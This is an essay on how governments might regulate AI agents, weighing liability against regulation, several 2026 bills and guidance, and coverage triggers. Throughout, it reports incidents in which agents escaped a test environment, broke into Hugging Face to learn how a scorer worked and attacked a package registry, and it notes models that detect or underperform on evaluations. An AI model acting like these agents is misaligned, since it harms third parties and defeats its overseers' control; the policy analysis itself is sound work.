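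Later that year, however, both companies stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised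 scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that competition does not always defeat caution, and that developers will sometimes accept losses for the sake of safety, at least soon after a danger appears. A company in a race loses valuable weeks when it pauses training, and it loses sales when it cancels a release. The Astra decision is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model. The pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed incidents that had already done damage.

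Why they did so is harder to establish. Concern for safety, fear of lawsuits and a wish to avoid regulation would all have led to the same announcements. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. If AI companies were partly trying to prevent a law, their restraint is poor evidence of how they would behave without the threat of one. A company that starts a voluntary pause also decides when to end it, and by December AISI had already tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

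The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may last longer, because it commits several companies at once. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If the signatories keep to it, they will have the outside scrutiny that Responsible Care lacked in its first years, and each will have less reason to fear that the others are cutting corners. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). After only a few months, it is too early to tell who is right.

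### When the prospect of paying is enough

A firm's safety promises matter less if it expects to pay for damage caused by its carelessness. Liability lets a victim sue the firm for compensation after harm occurs, whereas regulation sets precautions beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a journal in 1984), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four factors that bear on the choice between them. These factors carry over well to software that acts by itself.

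| Factor | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when | What is different about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Firms know more than the regulator | The regulator knows more than firms | Developers know their own models; a regulator could compare incidents across firms |
| Ability to pay | The firm can pay for all the harm | The harm may exceed its assets | A small firm can deploy a very capable model |
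| Chance of escaping suit | Victims know whom to sue | Harm is hard to trace or thinly spread | An agent may act through several firms' systems |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there are few cases to hear | Cases are frequent or costly and checks are cheap | Both may need experts to read very long logs |

Suppose a developer can buy a precaution for $10 million that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 1%. The precaution saves society $20 million in expectation, twice what it costs. A firm that would have to pay the full $1 billion would buy it. But a firm that can pay only $300 million would save 2% of that, or $6 million, in expectation, so it would not buy the precaution.

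Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models this generally. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that has assets y and faces a suit with probability q instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. The firm takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

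In the invented example, the firm buys the precaution only if it expects to pay at least $500 million after an accident, because 2% of that is $10 million, the cost of the precaution. The two weaknesses of liability can therefore combine to stop a firm from buying the precaution when neither would alone. A firm with $700 million that is certain to be sued expects to save $14 million, so it buys the precaution. A firm that can pay in full but has only a 60% chance of being sued expects to save $12 million, so it also buys it. A firm with $700 million and a 60% chance of being sued expects to save $8.4 million, so it does not.

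Regulation has a weakness too, because a regulator may not know which firms are dangerous. For example, ten firms might each be able to buy the same $10 million precaution. One firm could cause $1 billion of harm, and the precaution would prevent $20 million of expected harm there. The other nine could cause only $100 million each, so it would prevent $2 million of expected harm at each of them. A rule for all ten would cost $100 million and prevent $38 million of expected harm. A regulator that could not tell the firms apart would do better to require nothing, but the dangerous firm would then remain as dangerous as before.

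Liability can solve that problem if the dangerous firm knows its own risk and can pay damages. The firm then takes the precaution without anyone having to identify it as dangerous, and the regulator can set a lower minimum that suits the other firms. Shavell therefore concludes, in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. But if firms are always sued and can pay in full, liability alone gives the best result. If they are very unlikely to be sued or can pay very little, liability doesn't change their behaviour, and regulation alone does as well as the two together.

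AI developers' position between these extremes depends on the harm. The largest could pay a $1 billion claim, but none could pay for the kind of catastrophe that Bengio and colleagues fear, and a start-up that builds an agent on another company's model might be unable to pay even a much smaller claim. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between what developers owe and what they can pay. In *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, Keith (2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. An insurer that had to cover the whole $1 billion could afford to charge up to $20 million less to a client that took the precaution, but only if it could verify this.

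The larger problem may be that a developer could escape being sued. Even with the logs, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face announced the breach to connect it to OpenAI's own agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article, describes an attack in May 2026 on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers only later tied the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", and OpenAI said it was investigating. If the agents had left fewer clues, the victim might have had nobody to sue. A rule requiring firms to keep traceable logs would therefore also make liability work better.

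Shavell's basic model also assumes that each firm knows the risk it creates. In an extension, he supposes the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't. If firms underestimate the danger, they take too little care even when they can pay damages and expect to be sued, and a regulatory standard can correct for that. OpenAI's handling of the June 2026 alert suggests that a developer can misjudge its own agents. Regulators may misjudge them too, and usually have less information. The model explains when firms have an incentive to be careless, but it doesn't measure how careless AI firms are.

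### The case that existing law is enough

Someone who accepts all this may still think that the law already provides the right mixture. Four UK regulators took that view in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement of 30 October. The four, which make up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. They said that organisations which deploy agents remain responsible for them under existing law, as Poultney (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. In a letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they also set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

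General law has the advantage that nobody has to rewrite it for each new product. In March 2026 guidance, the CMA said that the same consumer law applies whether a business deals with its customers through people or AI agents (SCL's *When AI Acts*). The FCA similarly holds regulated financial firms responsible whether they build an AI system or buy one, and their duty to consumers includes avoiding foreseeable harm (The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). The FCA's Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI.

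Courts have also been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes how Air Canada refused a discount its chatbot had promised and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

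Negligence law covers many of the remaining cases. A claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Speakers at the panel that Keith covered asked whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment adequately, monitored its agents and acted quickly enough. A judge could answer these ordinary negligence questions without an AI statute. Product liability may also apply if an agent counts as a product, and American consumer law already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

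Existing law has had some effect. When Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK in November 2026, it changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA. It also agreed with the ICO on a voluntary arrangement for monitoring and reporting as the product develops, according to Legal 500. Neither step required a new law, and the regulators did not have to wait for anyone to be harmed.

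But Muse is an example of regulation at work. Meta was dealing with public authorities that have staff and legal powers, so the case suggests that Britain may not need new rules for consumer agents, not that firms need no rules at all. The regulators also have doubts about their own reach. In April 2026 the same forum said that agentic AI was outpacing existing oversight (MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026)). Rathi told the committee that tools which give general financial information fall outside regulation, and that Parliament might eventually have to move the boundary. Malcolm (2026) of the ICO acknowledged in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities* that agents raise some new legal questions. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

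These laws also work better for the phone-contract agent, where there is a paying customer, a known seller and a loss that shows up on a bank statement, than for an agent that a developer runs only for its own research. The research agent has no consumer to mislead and no terms for the CMA to amend, so its victims would have to rely mainly on negligence and hacking law after the event. The case for a new rule is therefore stronger for internal use, and for harm that is too large or too hard to trace for lawsuits to deter.

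### Foreseeable harm and reasonable care

Autonomy makes negligence harder to prove. Defendants are not usually liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and firms sell agents for their ability to find their own way to a goal, which makes any harm an agent causes harder to foresee. Under AB 316, defendants can still contest both causation and foreseeability.

The Business Times describes a hypothetical case from a discussion paper by a working group convened by Singapore's media and technology authority. A user tells her personal agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, leaking other people's personal information. The agent's reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The user did not ask for a hack, and the developer had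 never heard of the company whose server the agent attacked. A court may hesitate to find that either owed that company a duty of care.

A defendant normally needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, so the difficulty is smaller than it first appears. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer of capable agents would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one of them breaking into a stranger's computer. A claimant's lawyer could also quote leaders of prominent AI companies, who have said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may suffer as a result (Hawthorne, Law360, 2026).

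But the same statements also help the defendant, because if even the best safeguards sometimes fail, a failure does not prove that the firm was careless. The claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the firm left out, and courts have few earlier cases or settled professional standards to guide them. They would have to work out, years later, how a careful developer would have isolated a test or responded to an alert in 2026. A safe practice standard could give them a benchmark. It would do less good if compliance were a complete defence, since a firm that knew its agent was unusually dangerous would have no reason to do more than the minimum. In Shavell's joint system, a firm that meets the standard can still be held liable.

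Working out who was careless is harder when several firms are involved. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) warned that greater autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and errors that spread from one agent to another may obscure responsibility. Some firms are trying to settle the question by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not normally stop an injured third party from suing the provider, but it can shift the cost from the provider, which knows the model best, to a customer that knows less about it and may have less money.

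### Bills to widen liability

Some American legislators want to change the law on liability instead of prescribing safe practices. On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either the operator or the developer.

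Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would also create grounds for suing the operators and developers of agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither bill had become law by 18 November, the date of the article. The law firm expects the new Congress to take up AI safety but considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

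The Hawley–Murphy bill would ease the problem of foreseeability, because a claimant would need to show only that the developer knew or should have known what the agent could do, not that it expected an attack on a particular company. Developers already test for hacking ability, so this evidence will often exist. A developer might test less in order to know less, although the words "had reason to know" are meant to discourage that. The threat of prison, which Murphy emphasised, would also apply to executives whose company could not pay for the damage. Some speakers on the panel that Keith covered cautioned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

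Hawley predicted that developers who expected to be liable would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. That agrees with Shavell's analysis, at least for firms that victims can find and that can pay. But the bill deals only with hacking, and an agent can do serious damage without hacking, for example by making ruinous payments from an account it has permission to use. The bill would also do little for a victim who cannot tell whose agent was responsible. And it leaves open what counts as a reasonable safeguard, so unless someone defines that in advance, developers will learn it from a court after the harm has occurred.

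## The kinds of rules and whom they cover

The Hawley–Murphy bill would leave courts to decide, after an accident, which safeguards a developer should have had. A legislature that wants to decide this in advance must choose how much to leave to firms' judgment and which firms to cover. The third premise, that governments can write useful rules now, depends heavily on these choices, because a rule that fails in one form may work in another.

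### Six kinds of rule

A government could regulate the phone-contract agent in at least six ways:

| Kind of rule | What it might require | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish how often the agent chose the wrong contract in tests | Which facts outsiders need, and whether the published ones are true |
| Management-based | Write a plan for preventing unwanted payments, and follow it | What a serious plan looks like, and whether the firm keeps to it |
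| Performance-based | Make no more than one unauthorised payment in 100,000 switches | How to measure the result |
| Prescriptive | Ask the user to confirm every payment above £50 | Which precaution works, for every firm the rule covers |
| Licence | Sell the agent only after the regulator has approved it | Enough about each product to judge it before anyone uses it |
| Ban | Do not build agents that can move money | Which products do more harm than good however careful the maker is |

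Prescriptive rules suit an industry in which firms work in much the same way and everyone knows the best precaution. If firms differ but the regulator can measure the harm, it can set a limit and let each firm decide how to meet it. Neither approach suits developers of advanced agents, because nobody knows the best way to contain an agent and serious failures may be too rare to measure. This helps explain why the first laws on frontier models mostly require firms to plan and publish.

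### Publishing a plan and following it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, combines disclosure with management. It took effect in January 2026. As Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In its framework, a developer describes how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, including risks from models the developer uses only internally, but each developer sets its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The developer must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

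The regulator therefore needs to know only whether the developer did what it said it would, not how to contain an agent. But a developer can comply easily by promising very little, and it can also change its promise. SB 53 allows a change like Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Connecticut's law goes less far. According to Tam, it concentrates on internal company channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

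Another weakness of disclosure on its own is that a firm can only publish results from tests it has run. A duty to publish test results would fill some of the gaps in Staufer and colleagues' index, but it could also discourage a firm from running a test that might embarrass it. A management rule that requires the test removes the temptation to skip it.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models go further than California's. Under the AI Act, all providers of such models must supply technical documentation to the firms that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on how to carry them out.

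Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It must examine four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It reports its findings to the Commission's AI Office when it brings the model to market. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets its duties under the Act in some other way.

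The AI Office can question whether a developer's assessment was good enough, as well as whether the developer did what it promised. Judging an assessment takes considerable expertise, since the developer will usually know the model better than the Office does. Without it, the process can turn into paperwork, with no more effect than the chemical industry's unchecked codes.

### Fixing the result or the method

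Limits on car exhaust are performance-based rules. The regulator sets the limit for a pollutant and the manufacturer decides how to meet it. Volkswagen evaded such limits by fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. American regulators exposed the practice in 2015. An AI model that detects when it is being evaluated could defeat a performance-based rule in a similar way, possibly without its developer intending it.

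Some results are easier to verify. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems but let them choose the method. An inspector could test that ability in a drill, though a firm that passes could still fail to shut down its system in an emergency.

The AI Act includes a prescriptive rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. An inspector can check the records for two names, but it is harder to tell whether the second person looked carefully or simply agreed with the first.

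The objection that early standards lock in poor practice also applies most strongly to prescriptive rules. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a regulator had approved a network barrier design because GPT-5.6 Sol could not get through it. AISI's later tests suggest that Astra might have got through it within months of the approval. A firm could have kept using the barrier, and the official approval would have falsely reassured its customers.

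The regulator could have avoided some of this by requiring each firm to test its barriers against its most capable model, and by setting a date to review the rule. Regular review has drawbacks, since firms cannot plan around a rule that keeps changing and each review gives lobbyists a new chance to influence it. But not every practice is likely to become obsolete. It is hard to imagine an advance in AI that would make it a mistake to record what an agent did. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical instructions, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

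### Licences and bans

Under a licence, a firm needs the regulator's approval before it can go ahead, as with new medicines. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would require a licence for advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing systems and need its final approval before releasing them to the public. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the department had written its rules.

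The department would have to judge each system before anyone had used it, mainly from test results, which are weak evidence of how an agent will behave. It could reject a safe system, and people would lose benefits they never knew about, or approve a dangerous one, and the developer could later cite the approval. Approval before release would also come too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents did their damage during testing. The requirement to submit a plan before development might have helped more, if the department had insisted on a test network with no route to the internet.

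Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to judge each product, but someone has to define what is forbidden, which the sponsors of this bill have found difficult. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Three weeks later, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted a narrower definition, which requires the system to exceed human abilities in most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity.

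The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call describes as including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria in the bill, including the abilities to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. Existing models have some of these abilities, as AISI's supply-chain simulation and the Hugging Face breach showed, so the bill may outlaw products already on sale if a single ability is enough to trigger the ban. If the ban requires all of them, it may not apply until a system is already very dangerous.

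A mistake in the definition would have serious consequences, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Supporters would reply that a vague boundary is tolerable when the alternative might be human extinction. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. The penalties would also keep cautious developers well away from the boundary, which is partly the intent, but they would equally deter harmless work near it.

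In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base the boundary on how much control people give up, which they divide into five levels. At the lowest, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the second it chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools and how to use them, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance, and they think nobody should build agents that do this. The phone-contract agent is one level lower, because people have decided which functions are available to it.

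Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and assessed the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, as do some benefits, such as assistance to users. They did not compare accident rates, so their reasoning supports the ranking of the levels better than the decision to ban the highest.

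Their definition also depends on what counts as a limit. Programmers already use agents that write and run code inside a closed environment, and these would presumably be allowed. The agents in the July incident escaped from such an environment. To know beforehand that they were "fully autonomous", a regulator would have had to know that the barriers would fail. In practice, the regulator would have to specify how strong the barriers must be, which would turn the ban into a containment standard. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban on long-term planning agents has a similar problem.

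### What brings a firm under a rule

Legislators have often avoided these questions by choosing a trigger that is easier to measure than danger. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as does S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would set up a federal testing programme.

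A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also begin at 10²⁵. If so, it would cover some new models trained with less computing power than Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

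Compute roughly indicates a model's capabilities but is less useful for predicting an agent's behavior. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that much of an agent's ability to reason and plan comes from computation while it runs, which a threshold on training compute leaves out. But a limit on computation during use would be hard to apply, because an agent can store the results of one run for another, several agents can work in parallel, and an agent that continues to learn blurs the distinction between training and use.

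Some legislators prefer to base coverage on the cost of training. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $133 million, so the bill would cover the model. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $67 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable.

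The other possible triggers are revenue, measured capability, field of use and how far the agent operates on its own. They are easiest to compare by applying them to the agents in the July incident and to a shopping agent that a start-up built on another company's model.

| Trigger | Agents in the July incident | Start-up's shopping agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably covered | Covers the model's developer, not the start-up | Ignores tools and computation during use |
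| Company revenue | Covered | Not covered | Misses a small firm with a dangerous agent |
| Measured capability | Covered, if the tests include hacking | Probably not covered | A model may underperform in the test |
| Field of use | Probably not covered, as research | Covered only if the rule lists consumer payments | Misses general-purpose and internal agents |
| Autonomous operation | Covered | Depends on how many steps it may take alone | Misses harm done in a few steps |

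No single trigger both covers dangerous models and spares harmless firms. Legislators can combine triggers, but the effect depends on whether a developer must meet all of them or only one. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small firms, including any with a dangerous model. A rule that applied when either condition was met would close that gap but burden more harmless firms.

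### Counting an agent's steps

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes to regulate agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. Osogami argues that developers can identify and remove harmful single actions when they build an agent, and that short combinations are not much more dangerous. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions the agent has optimised for a goal are safe, so the law should forbid such sequences. In the simplest version, the law could allow sequences of T actions once experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, so the limit could rise gradually.

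This has the practical advantage that a regulator needs only a list of the agent's actions, which the agent's own software can record. The regulator doesn't need to know the state of everything the agent might affect, which is impossible on the open internet.

An agent that can do harm in a few steps is a problem for the proposal. For example, an agent with access to a company's bank account can empty it with one payment. Osogami would have the developer remove harmful actions beforehand, but whether a payment is harmful depends on the amount, the recipient and the balance, and the developer can't remove all payments from an agent that exists to make them. The example shows that a limit on steps could not be the only rule for agents, though it doesn't refute Osogami's argument, which concerns human extinction and irreversible catastrophe.

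The opposite case is an agent that renames 20,000 holiday photographs. With a limit of 100 steps, it would have to stop about 200 times for someone's approval, and after the first few most people would approve without looking. Osogami would allow a long sequence if it is similar enough to one with a record of very low risk. That would probably let the photograph agent run without these stops, but somebody has to decide what "similar enough" means, and much of the rule depends on that judgement.

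The proposal also needs a rule for counting actions. An agent can put a thousand commands into one script and run it as a single action, or a thousand agents can each take a few steps and leave notes for the others, much as OpenAI's agents did. A regulator would have to count the commands inside a script and add up the steps of agents that work together.

No one could test every short sequence before raising the limit either, because an agent with 20 possible actions has 8,000 sequences of three actions and 3.2 million of five. A step count, used alongside firm limits on what an agent can access, would be more useful for deciding when the agent needs closer monitoring or a person's approval. The photograph agent could then run all night in a backed-up folder, and the payment agent would need permission for its first large transfer.

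### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered Hugging Face

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI publicly confirmed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. They cited the breach as an example of the risks they had in mind, but they had not written the bill in response to it. The posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The incident is therefore a fair test of whether Lieu and Moran had anticipated this kind of failure.

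The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered firms to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Firms would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a firm that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day.

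The first obstacle is the bill's definition of a covered firm, which must offer the technology to third parties and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. One of the models in the July incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no customers and no revenue. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that another was GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol earned nothing in 2025 because OpenAI had not yet launched it. Read literally, the bill exempts any new model until the year after it has earned $500 million. A court might avoid this odd result by treating a company's successive models as one technology.

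The second obstacle is that the draft doesn't count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and the draft defines it as testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were on the internet and inside another company's systems. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that ExploitGym was still "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident like this one.

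If the exclusion did not apply, the breach would probably qualify as a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack another company to learn how a scorer worked. The draft covers such scenarios even if they do not kill 10 people or cause $100 million in damage.

The department could fix part of the problem without Congress. The draft requires it to update the definitions of covered firms and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that. But this power does not cover the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could change the testing exclusion. Some exclusion is sensible, because without one firms would have to report every alarming result they produced on purpose in a laboratory, and they might test less. Congress could limit the exclusion to events whose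 effects stay inside the test environment. It could also apply the bill to internal use.

Even an amended bill might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have stopped the test after the alert of 27 June but let it continue, and the attack was over before the company recognised that its own agents were involved. A report within 15 days and a government shutdown order would both have come even later. A rule specifying when a developer must stop would have addressed this failure more directly than a rule requiring the developer to be able to stop.

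### Small firms, foreign rivals and open models

Some compliance costs, such as lawyers, record-keeping and outside examiners, hardly vary with the size of the firm. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $500 million and half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out.

The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the Kill Switch bill only partly address this. A large developer can pass its obligations on by contract, and Tam advises companies that use frontier models to check their agreements for new safety and reporting duties. A small deployer may then have to do much of the paperwork even though the law does not cover it. Rules that vary with what an agent can do would be fairer. A start-up whose agent can make one payment of £50 should not need the safety programme of a company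 whose agents can attack networks.

Another objection is that strict rules will move the work elsewhere. If the United States paused and China did not, the argument goes, the most powerful systems would still exist, but in a country whose safety practices Americans could not influence. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and others had raised this objection to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

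The objection is persuasive against a long unilateral pause. It is much weaker against a duty to keep logs or isolate a dangerous test, because few companies would leave the country to avoid a modest cost. Moving abroad also may not free them from the rules. The AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, so a developer that left Europe would also have to give up its European customers to avoid the Act. Internal development is easier to move because it doesn't depend on selling to customers.

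Open-weight models pose a harder problem because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. The Kill Switch bill covers firms that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, so it may not cover a company that only publishes its model for download. In that case, the bill would apply only to systems that developers can already shut down. The bill does instruct the department to consider how firms make their models' weights available when it updates the definitions, but changing the definitions would not let developers recall copies that people have already downloaded.

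A regulator can require tests before an open model's weights are published, and can regulate the businesses that deploy the model afterwards. It has little power over an anonymous individual who removes the safeguards at home. Strict rules for hosted agents could leave the public less safe than lighter rules would if they made open models more attractive to such people.

### Resilience instead of prior restraint

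Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case against licences and bans in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society the way electricity and the internet did, as organisations slowly learn to use it. New methods may arrive quickly, but firms take years or decades to redesign their work around them, which they argue gives society time to notice problems and respond.

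Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a model is often the wrong place to prevent misuse. A persuasive email may be part of a marketing campaign or a fraud, and the model that writes it usually has too little context to distinguish them. Email filters, browsers and banks have more. Restricting who may build powerful models requires ever tighter control as the cost of building them falls, and it makes everyone dependent on a few companies whose faults then affect all of society. They would prefer governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They favour measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as stronger defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

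The Hugging Face breach supports part of this argument, because better protection of login details would have made the attack harder, whoever the attacker was. But it also shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption. One of the attacking models was a research model that no customer had adopted. An agent inside a laboratory can affect the outside world long before businesses reorganise their work around it, so defenders may have days rather than decades to adapt.

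Resilience also requires that people can recover. Society can absorb many badly chosen phone contracts and learn from them, but it could not learn in the same way from the catastrophes that Bengio and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such catastrophes much less likely. Much of their disagreement with supporters of licensing is about this likelihood and about whether restrictions would reduce the danger or merely concentrate it.

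Narayanan and Kapoor's case applies much less to safe practice standards. Defenders need incident reports to learn from, and some developers will not publish them unless the law requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend technical controls, such as monitoring an AI system and giving it no more access than its task requires. They disagree far less with the supporters of SB 53 than with Sanders and Casar.

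### One national rulebook or many

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group for technology companies, objects more to the number of separate state AI laws than to regulation itself, and wants one national standard instead. Companies that operate across the country would otherwise have to follow different definitions, deadlines and procedures, which raises their costs and slows the adoption of AI. In a May 2026 letter, the group warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment" and asked Connecticut's governor to veto an AI bill, but he signed it.

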